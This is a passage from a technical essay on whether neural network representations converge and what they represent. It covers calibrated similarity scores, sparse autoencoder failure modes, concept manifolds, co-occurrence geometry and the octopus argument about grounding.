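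Researchers add to this effect when they compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that pictures are paired with the wrong captions, and then finding the best match again. They repeat this many times and use the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as a threshold. They then rescale the scores so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

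*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Shuffling would probably not remove this similarity, because even an untrained network tends to map similar inputs to similar vectors.

### What this means for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

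*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It characterises a representation by its kernel, the function that gives the inner product of the vectors for any two inputs. The hypothesis is therefore about the kind of similarity that superposition distorts.

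The best-known test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image and its caption, it measured how many of the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model were also among the ten nearest in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

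Superposition and chance could each make measured similarity rise with model size, even if larger models shared no more features than smaller ones. Interference from superposition lowers similarity scores, and a wider model can encode the same features with less interference, which raises its score. Chance similarity inflates scores on measures such as CKA, and this inflation grows with width.

When Gröger and colleagues removed the chance component from similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA scores and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023 at any width. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this conclusion the Aristotelian Representation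 Hypothesis.

Shuffling corrects for chance but not for superposition. Lower interference should also help wider models preserve neighbours better, so it could still explain part of the trend that remains after shuffling. Researchers would have to compare recovered features across models of different sizes to find out.

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have hidden a trend in CKA. The threshold tends to follow whichever layer has the highest chance similarity, even if the best real match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes, neither figure is strong evidence of a trend. When they chose the layers in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. Clipping extreme activations during data preparation also mattered.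 Without it, rising trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap in the BLOOMZ family became falling ones. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangements converge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement beyond local neighbourhoods by connecting all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and comparing which inputs were linked. Larger models agreed more on the links, but this trend flattened as the comparison required the lengths of the links to agree more closely. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so agreement on links is still mostly agreement on neighbours.

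Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large one, it may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

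Superposition could contribute to this fall, because small errors in distance matter more when many items are almost equally close. But two vision models presumably also arrange their features differently, and Koepke and colleagues found that overlap within one modality stayed stable. Shi and colleagues did find a smaller fall for pairs of vision models, about 38% for each tenfold increase in the number of images, compared with 73% for vision and language. Interference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between pictures and captions.

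Landau and Keren argue that even if better measurements showed full agreement, that agreement would not determine what the networks represent. The disjunction problem would arise for both networks. Liu and colleagues' formula illustrates the point, because we could replace every feature in both networks with a different one without changing the score, as long as the Gram matrices stayed the same.

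Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical example of this problem, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. The two problems seem to me to need separate solutions, because calibration can show that a match between networks is not accidental, but even a genuine match does not determine what the networks represent.

Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They recommend supporting claims about content by studying what the activations contribute to particular tasks and how later parts of the network use them. Low similarity is also inconclusive about content, since two networks with exactly the same features can score 0.09.

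## Recovering separate features from a superposed code

Superposition distorts similarities between whole activation vectors, so it seems sensible to separate each vector into features first and look for resemblance among those. The structural correspondence would then link feature directions, or how strongly each is active, to things in the world. This corrects misleading similarity scores in simulations, where researchers know the true features. In a trained network they don't, and the features they extract may reflect the extraction method as much as the network.

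### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$, using a function $\sigma$ (a ReLU or something similar) that sets most entries to 0. The decoder then adds up one direction for each active entry to get $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. An entry, together with its encoder weights and decoder direction, is called a latent.

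Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on activity, often $\lambda\sum_i f_i$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse approximation of $x$. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries instead of using this penalty.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three feature directions: (1, 0) for "about cats", (0.8, 0.6) for "happy" and (−1, 0) for "about dogs". A happy text with a lot about cats has the vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6). With all biases at 0, this SAE takes it apart correctly:

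| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About cats | 1, −1.33 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Happy | 0, 1.67 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| About dogs | −1, 1.33 | −1, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The encoder weights differ from the decoder directions because the readouts for cats and dogs have to correct for the overlap with the "happy" direction. The SAE fails on texts about both cats and dogs because the cat and dog directions cancel each other out.

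### When a vector has only one sparse description

These weights were easy to choose because we knew the directions. Even with known directions, a vector might be the sum of two different short lists of features. A classical result rules this out when the directions overlap little enough. If all directions have length 1 and no two have an inner product larger than $\mu$ in magnitude, a vector has at most one description with $k$ or fewer features, provided that

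$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

To see why, suppose there were two. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Scale the weights so that the largest in absolute value is 1, and take the inner product of the sum with that direction. The direction itself contributes 1, and the others contribute at most $(2k-1)\mu$ in absolute value, which is less than 1, so the total cannot be zero.

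With ten active features, sparse recovery is guaranteed to work if every overlap is below 1/19, or about 0.05. It often works even when overlaps are well above this limit.

Resemblance among features shows up as overlap between their directions, and the guarantee requires that overlap to be small. Neighbours on an evenly spaced ring of seven days have an inner product of 0.62, and any three directions in a plane have some weighted sum that equals zero. The guarantee therefore does not cover the days as seven separate features, at least if several could be active at once.

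The problem is also harder for an SAE than the theorem describes, because an SAE has to learn the directions from unlabelled vectors, and its encoder makes a single pass instead of searching for the best short list of them.

### Different runs find different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7 in both cases.

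Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. The shared latents are not accidental, because random directions in a layer with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. Longer training, smaller dictionaries and the older type of SAE with a penalty on total activity all increased the overlap.

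### Larger dictionaries change the units

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether this improved its approximation of the layer's activations. If it did, the added latent captured something the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller SAE approximated badly.

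Leask and colleagues also found that latents in large SAEs are often compounds, so we can't conclude that a large enough dictionary would be complete. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents, and the second SAE described each direction with about four of its own latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the breakdown is far from exact, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

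An example with coloured shapes shows why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn compound features. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, two of them active for each object. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The second solution is sparser, but it replaces a compositional code with a local one.

Both SAEs could rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but only the first places objects that share a property closer together in its code. In the second, only the decoder directions preserve the resemblance, because the direction for blue squares overlaps with the one for blue circles. Whether the recovered code mirrors the objects would therefore depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

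### Latents that fail to respond

Another problem arises when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, the total activity for "short" is 2. A single latent that points midway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activity of 1.41. The penalty on total activity therefore favours an "S" latent that stays off for "short", plus a "short" latent that includes the S direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption and distinguish it from feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broad one, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L.

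In a toy layer with four perpendicular features, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the SAE absorbed the second.

Chanin and colleagues then found the same thing in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A different latent, specific to "short", had only a small component along the S direction, but it was about five times as active as the first latent and so contributed about as much of that direction. Deleting this second latent's contribution damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. The deletion had little effect if they removed the component along the S direction beforehand.

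In this case the model was using the S direction all along, and the division into latents came from the SAE. The label "starts with S" also fails Shea's two-way condition, because "short" starts with S but doesn't activate the latent.

### Evidence for a stable core

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that there are true units to find, though the results so far might suggest otherwise. They also argue that small SAEs find the most common units first. They compare an SAE to someone inventing a limited vocabulary. A person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could use one word for both, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own, and so has a reason to adopt the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk". Their theorem makes this argument precise for features that occur often enough and sometimes occur apart.

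The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. This was tested on two embedding models, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, again at a cosine of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median share for principal components was 1%, so similar data alone do not explain the agreement.

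They also tracked how well a single latent could detect words starting with "a". Detection got worse as the SAE grew, as expected from splitting, but improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. Some splitting and absorption may therefore result from forcing the code to be too sparse.

These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. The 70% figure comes from small dictionaries, which hold common features, and the 30% figure from one with 131,000 latents, many of them rare. Paulo and Belrose also found that latents shared by all nine SAEs tended to be active often, although some unshared ones were active even more often. Trained networks probably have a stable core of common feature directions and a long tail that depends on the run. But embedding models may differ from the inner layers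 of a language model. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that small groups of directions never come close to cancelling, which again excludes a flat ring of days.

### Good scores from partly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if SAEs disagree, we cannot use the usual scores to tell which one is right.

They began with artificial vectors in 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. With those frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can rebuild the vectors fairly well while missing nearly all the others. The test was also hard, because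 20 active features is close to the limit for sparse recovery in 100 dimensions. Yet when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none.

For real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown, they built SAEs that could learn only in part. Some had fixed random decoder directions, some had fixed random encoder weights, and some had decoder directions that had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Here are the scores they highlight:

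| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One latent identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Edits change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A "random" direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to go from being perpendicular to a feature direction to having a cosine of 0.6 with it. SAEs with completely fixed decoder directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on edits. But Korznikov and colleagues have a good case that a readable label and a successful edit do not identify the network's own directions. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept. They present this as a criticism of the tests, so trained SAEs may still find something real.

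### What happens to a ring or a curve

An SAE's dictionary consists of straight directions, so it needs several of them to represent a ring of weekdays. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point on a flat ring, with at most two active at a time. With seven latents, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time, so training a large dictionary for sparsity will tend to produce this arrangement.

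In the seven-latent solution, each day activates a different latent at the same strength. Every pair of days is therefore the same distance apart (1.41), and the code no longer arranges the days in a ring. Their order is preserved only in the dictionary's Gram matrix, where the overlap between two decoder directions is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

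In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a representation manifold if the same small group of latents rebuilds all of it. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate stretches. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many overlapping latents each cover part of the manifold and no small group can rebuild all of it.

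The first test of this used 48 artificial manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, mixed together in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. Using fewer active latents shattered the shapes, and using many more diluted them.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept only the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they selected latents one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct it. The approximation kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which by their definitions means the SAEs had diluted the manifolds.

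For weekdays, individual latents responded to particular days. For years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to a particular final digit and others that responded to a particular decade. If such latents were either on or off, 1907 would be as close to 1917 as to 1908, since it shares one latent with each. That code resembles how years are written more than their chronological order, even though the underlying activations form a curve.

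To recover a curve from an SAE, researchers must find its latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosines between their directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that this failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperatures, while patterns of joint activity worked much better. However, they compared only three latents for each. They also argue that manifolds could explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. The three latents spaced 120 degrees apart work equally well if we rotate them all by 60 degrees. No new direction then has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one, so two SAEs could represent the same ring without sharing any of these latents.

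### Fitting one manifold at a time

Modell's Manifold Probe avoids the dictionary. The researcher names a concept, such as release date, and supplies its value $z$ for many inputs. The method assumes that each activation vector is a sum

$$x=\phi(z)+\eta(\xi)$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the point on the concept's manifold, $\xi$ is everything else about the input and $\eta(\xi)$ is its contribution. It also assumes that $z$ and $\xi$ are statistically independent.

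The first stage looks for a function $f$ of the value and a linear readout of the activations that agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-w\cdot x-b)^2\big]$$

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f=0$ would be the best solution. The search then repeats for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The second stage predicts the activations from each function $f_k$, which gives the direction $u_k$ that encodes $f_k$. The estimated manifold is $u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z)$.

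The two stages are needed because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to write it. In the example of weekdays in French sentences, the weights (1, 0, −0.75) read a day's position along the first axis and cancel the French contribution. But the day itself moves the vector along (1, 0, 0), which the second stage finds by averaging over French and English. If the French texts mentioned Monday unusually often, the average would mix some French into this direction.

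That is a concern for release dates, because a song's year is related to its genre. Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and set aside half of each for testing. He gave Llama 2-7b names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and applied the probe to the activation vector at the last token. In layer 16, the easiest function of release date to predict was almost the year itself. Five functions that each picked out roughly one period had test $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44, so the decades are only loosely separated. For places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

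Modell also tested whether the time manifold affects the model's answers. For each of 1,400 works, Modell added a multiple of $\phi(z)$ for a chosen year at the last token of the title, then measured how much probability the model gave to years within two of the chosen year. The intervention was most effective at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the release date remained just as readable in those later layers.

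Newman objected that a match always exists. Here the researcher fixes the domain and the label of every input beforehand, and the readouts have to work on titles not used in the fit. An arbitrary pairing of titles with years would fail that test. But the probe builds $f$ from smooth curves, so the fitted manifold is continuous whatever the activations are like. The evidence therefore comes from the predictions, since a plot would show a smooth line even if the network's own points did not form one. The method also tests only for the concept the researcher chooses, so it cannot reveal that the network organises songs by something other than date.

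### Whether features are all there is

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for anything dangerous. This plan relies on the strong feature hypothesis, that the whole computation consists of operations on feature directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. The weak version, that networks encode many features as directions, has a lot of support but does not imply the strong one.

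One problem is that there is no single way to divide the world into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further. In the limit, an SAE could have one latent for every training example, which would approximate those examples perfectly without helping anyone understand the network.

Some internal quantities may also have no counterpart in the input. If a network counts how often it has repeated a step, the count affects what the network does next, but a collection of texts that activate the count would probably look meaningless.

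The deepest objection comes from Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of continuations turned out well. It stores the preference as a number, but it need not have any state that represents the reason. Nor can every ability depend on consulting an internal representation, because consulting one is also an ability. To avoid an infinite regress, some abilities must work without this step. A network could therefore handle a domain well without having any vehicles for a structural account to map onto that domain.

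Defenders can reply that units in the next layer respond to inner products, so if several of them need the same information, it helps for that information to have its own direction. This makes feature directions likely for widely used features but does not show that they are all there is. Defenders can also drop the requirement that people understand every feature. The hypothesis then becomes hard to test, because a latent that seems meaningless could be either a failure of the SAE or a real feature that we don't understand. The persistence of latents across dictionary sizes is better evidence, but it supports a stable vocabulary for the network's states, while the chess example is about how a system gets from one state to the next. I think the strong version is probably false. A structural account of the weekday ring doesn't need it, because it requires only some directions that the network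 uses.

### Six levels of claims

Shi and colleagues separate six claims that researchers make about a feature. The last column lists evidence that would support each one.

| Level | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than one without access to the activations | Any successful probe |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder reads the feature accurately enough | A linear probe with a high score |
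| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's actual direction | Recovery of known directions, or agreement across runs |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with rebuilt activations | Running the model on an SAE's output |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Steering or deletion |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new interventions | Correct predictions made in advance |

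"Representation" at the first level means only that the activations carry information, which is much less than philosophers require. Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at another. A feature can be readable when its direction is unknown, and a rebuilt vector can preserve behaviour even if the network computes in some other way.

Linear probes provide evidence for the first two levels. SAEs are meant to reach the third, and the evidence that they do is fairly good for common features and poor for rare ones. Partly random SAEs edited facts about as well as fully trained ones, which suggests that an SAE can pass a fifth-level test without reaching the third level. The Manifold Probe reaches the second level in most layers of Llama 2-7b, and there is some evidence that it reaches the fifth in the earlier layers. In layers 20 and above, the release date can be read at that token,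 but changing it there has no effect.

None of the six levels covers relations between features. A network with seven separate rules for the weekdays could satisfy all six levels for each day, even though its ring of weekdays would explain none of its answers.

### Whether the network has the vehicles that a decoder finds

The network never runs the SAE, and its next layer multiplies the original activation vector by its own weights. But a direction is a property of the activations whether or not anyone has looked for it, so it goes too far to say that latents exist only for the researcher. The next layer could also carry out the SAE's encoder itself, since the encoder is a linear step followed by a ReLU, but this doesn't show that it does anything equivalent.

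Sometimes a recovered feature is clearly not one the network uses. For "short", the model relied on the S direction, which the SAE had split between two latents, so the direction found by the linear probe was a better candidate for the vehicle. Features that only sparse optimization can recover are even more doubtful candidates. The vector contains the information, but no part of the network responds to those features separately unless the network performs a similar search over several layers.

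A direction or a position on a manifold that an outside decoder identifies is only a candidate vehicle. It is a vehicle if the network's own later steps respond to that same direction or position, and treat it alike when other features vary. For a ring, the later steps must also respond to the relations between its points, because the network exploits those relations on the structural account.

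## Where the resemblance comes from, and whether it is to text or to the world

We can ask why a ring has its order before asking whether later layers respond to that order. The pentagon in the toy models held five independent features, so their positions on it were arbitrary. But the months in a language model lie in calendar order, and if the model has only received text, that order must come from something in the text. Overlap between feature directions, which distorts the similarities between activation vectors, partly explains it.

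### When interference helps

In toy models of superposition, features usually occur independently, but in real text they are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is much more likely than average to mention December.

Suppose "Christmas" and "December" always occur together, and a layer has one dimension for both. The opposite directions +1 and −1 worked well for rare, independent features, but here the two would cancel every time. If both features have the direction 0.71 instead, the layer's value is 1.41 whenever they occur. Reading it along 0.71 correctly gives 1 for each feature, with half coming from the feature itself and half from its partner.

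Lucas Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. To see how it works in general, let $f$ list the feature values, measured from their averages, and let $W$ hold the feature directions as its columns. The best linear reconstruction of $f$ is $Pf$, where $P=W^{\top}W$ projects onto the $m$ dimensions in which the data vary most. If the features vary together so closely that the data never leave those dimensions, the projection changes nothing:

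$$f_i=P_{ii}f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}f_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}f_j=(1-P_{ii})f_i$$

The sum is the interference from all the other features, and it equals the part of $f_i$ that the feature's own direction leaves out. For Christmas and December, $P_{ii}$ is 0.5.

Real features rarely match this closely. If a text mentions December but not Christmas, both readings are 0.5. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove the false reading for Christmas, but the bias also weakens the correct readings.

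A shared code also needs smaller weights. Storing every feature at full strength requires each feature's direction to have length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. For the projection, they add up to $m$, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for full-strength storage and 1,000 for the projection. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours the shared code.

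### Twelve features and ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with twelve on-off features placed around a circle like months. Each sample picked a point on the circle, and features near that point were more likely to be active. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the feature directions in the same ring. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular to one another, so the ring disappeared. The change probably comes at six because six dimensions are just enough for twelve features in opposite pairs.

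In this experiment, the feature directions mirror the data only when dimensions are scarce. But even with twelve dimensions, a researcher who averaged the activation vectors over all the samples containing each month might find a ring among the averages, because the average for "January", for example, would include the months that tend to occur with it. A ring among the averages therefore does not imply that the feature directions form a ring.

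The larger experiment used Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample recorded only which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, not their order. January appeared more often with February and December than with August. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged its directions for the months in a ring, in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in whose company they appeared.

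The overlaps helped with reconstruction. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was 0.2 instead of 1, but the other words improved the reading in 81% of the real passages that contained it. If a passage names every month, the months' effects on the reading for "Christmas" nearly cancel. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an $R^2$ near zero on their own and above 0.5 in real passages.

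Adding dimensions weakened these patterns, as in the small experiment. Words formed clear clusters by topic in 200 dimensions and looser ones in 800, but weight decay made the clusters clear again. Different groups lost their structure at different widths. The vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while those for the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay in order.

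The clusters also included words that the layer barely stored, with an $R^2$ below 0.3. These words still lay near related words because the autoencoder placed them along directions it had learned for more common words. A layer can therefore position an item correctly relative to others while carrying little information about whether that item is present.

### Maps that do not come from co-occurrence

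The words in these experiments are presence-coding features, so their arrangement depends on which of them occur together. But when a task requires value-coding features, such as coordinates, a network can form a map even if the data has no such co-occurrence pattern.

To produce value-coding features, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. Given two cities, the network had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. No pair appeared more than once, so neighbouring cities had no special tendency to occur together in the data. A linear probe still predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its fitting with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network had learned a map because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction.

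The network was right 98% of the time. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy was still 93%. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%. This map is good evidence of an exploited correspondence, although the researchers did not test whether moving cities on it would produce matching errors.

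To tell the two origins apart, we can check whether the arrangement follows co-occurrence in the data. This test may be inconclusive for months in a language model. Month names occur together in calendar order, but encoding positions in the year would also help a model answer questions such as "What is two months after May?"

### Why word counts produce rings and curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from word counts. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The inner product of two vectors approximates a score for how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance:

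$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words such as the names of months, this score depends only on how far apart the months are, so March and May have the same score as August and October. They call this property translation symmetry.

Four seasons are enough to show the effect. Suppose the score is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce all the scores exactly:

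| Season | First coordinate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons around a ring. We put in only a table of scores, so the ring comes from the pattern of which seasons occur together.

For any evenly spaced cycle with this symmetry, the coordinates are sines and cosines that go around once, twice, three times and so on. If the score falls exponentially with distance, the size of the $n$th pair of waves is approximately

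$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the score falls. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the two leading components shows a ring, and further components add ripples. This would explain why the loops for days and months in Mistral rise and fall in a third dimension. For a sequence with two ends, such as years, similar waves produce an open curve.

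The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a probe can combine the waves to recover the year. With $r$ components, the bound on the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as $1/r$ for positions along a line and as $1/\sqrt r$ for positions on a map.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a language model's internal activity. The symmetry can't be exact everywhere, though, because Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found that recent years take up much more of GPT-2's curve for the twentieth century than early ones do. If the symmetry were exact, every year would take up about the same length.

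The ring of months does not depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrence scores for 25,000 words, deleted every score between two months, and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the rest. The months still formed a ring in the right order (the plot left out May), and their vectors' inner products came close to the deleted scores.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that at time of year $t$, word $i$ has the probability

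$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where $t_i$ is the word's own peak and $g$ is largest at zero. Averaged over the year, the score for two words then depends only on the distance between their peaks. With thousands of seasonal words, deleting the 144 scores among twelve months hardly changes the main waves. In practice a handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

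### Text as the intermediary

The variable $t$ is the time of year. "Ski" and "December" occur together because it snows in December in the places that most English text describes. The ring therefore has a cause outside language, but the network receives only the effects of that cause on text.

This creates a problem for the structural account. Let $V$ be a relation among activation vectors, $T$ a relation among words in text and $H$ a relation among things in the world. Suppose that both of these correspondences hold:

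$$V(v_i,v_j)\leftrightarrow T(w_i,w_j)\leftrightarrow H(x_i,x_j)$$

So $V$ matches $H$, whatever the network does with $V$. Williams therefore argues that a match with the world may be a side effect. For example, a model might exploit a match between its activations and the way people use "turquoise" and "navy". Because people's use of these words matches the colours themselves, the activations would match the colours too, but that second match would not explain the model's success.

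The bag-of-words autoencoder seems to be an actual case of exploited structural correspondence. Its readout multiplies each active word by an overlap between directions, so it is sensitive to how the directions are related. If we moved December's direction to July's place on the ring, other words would contribute wrongly to the readout of "Christmas" and the errors would grow. The ring therefore meets both conditions that Williams takes from Shea, causal sensitivity and success relevance. But the autoencoder succeeds when it reproduces lists of words. If a government reordered the months and writers ignored the change, the autoencoder would perform equally well, so the exploited correspondence is with the text.

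### The octopus and a structural reply

The best-known version of a related worry is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its answers may sound sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, and nothing in the signals connects the word "coconut" to coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

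The argument is strongest if causal links to things are the only source of content. Anders Søgaard replies that structure can also connect words to things. People use words to talk about a world they share, so the relations among words come to resemble the relations among the things they name. If the resemblance is close enough and the structure is irregular enough, there is only one good way to match words with things, and no one has to point the things out. Colour terms, for example, are unevenly spaced. If they were all equally far apart on a sphere, more than one matching would fit equally well.

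The same reasoning applied to the unlabelled map of European cities, and Raizada and Connolly used it successfully on brain scans. It would not work for an evenly spaced ring of weekdays unless the days could be told apart by their positions relative to the network's other words.

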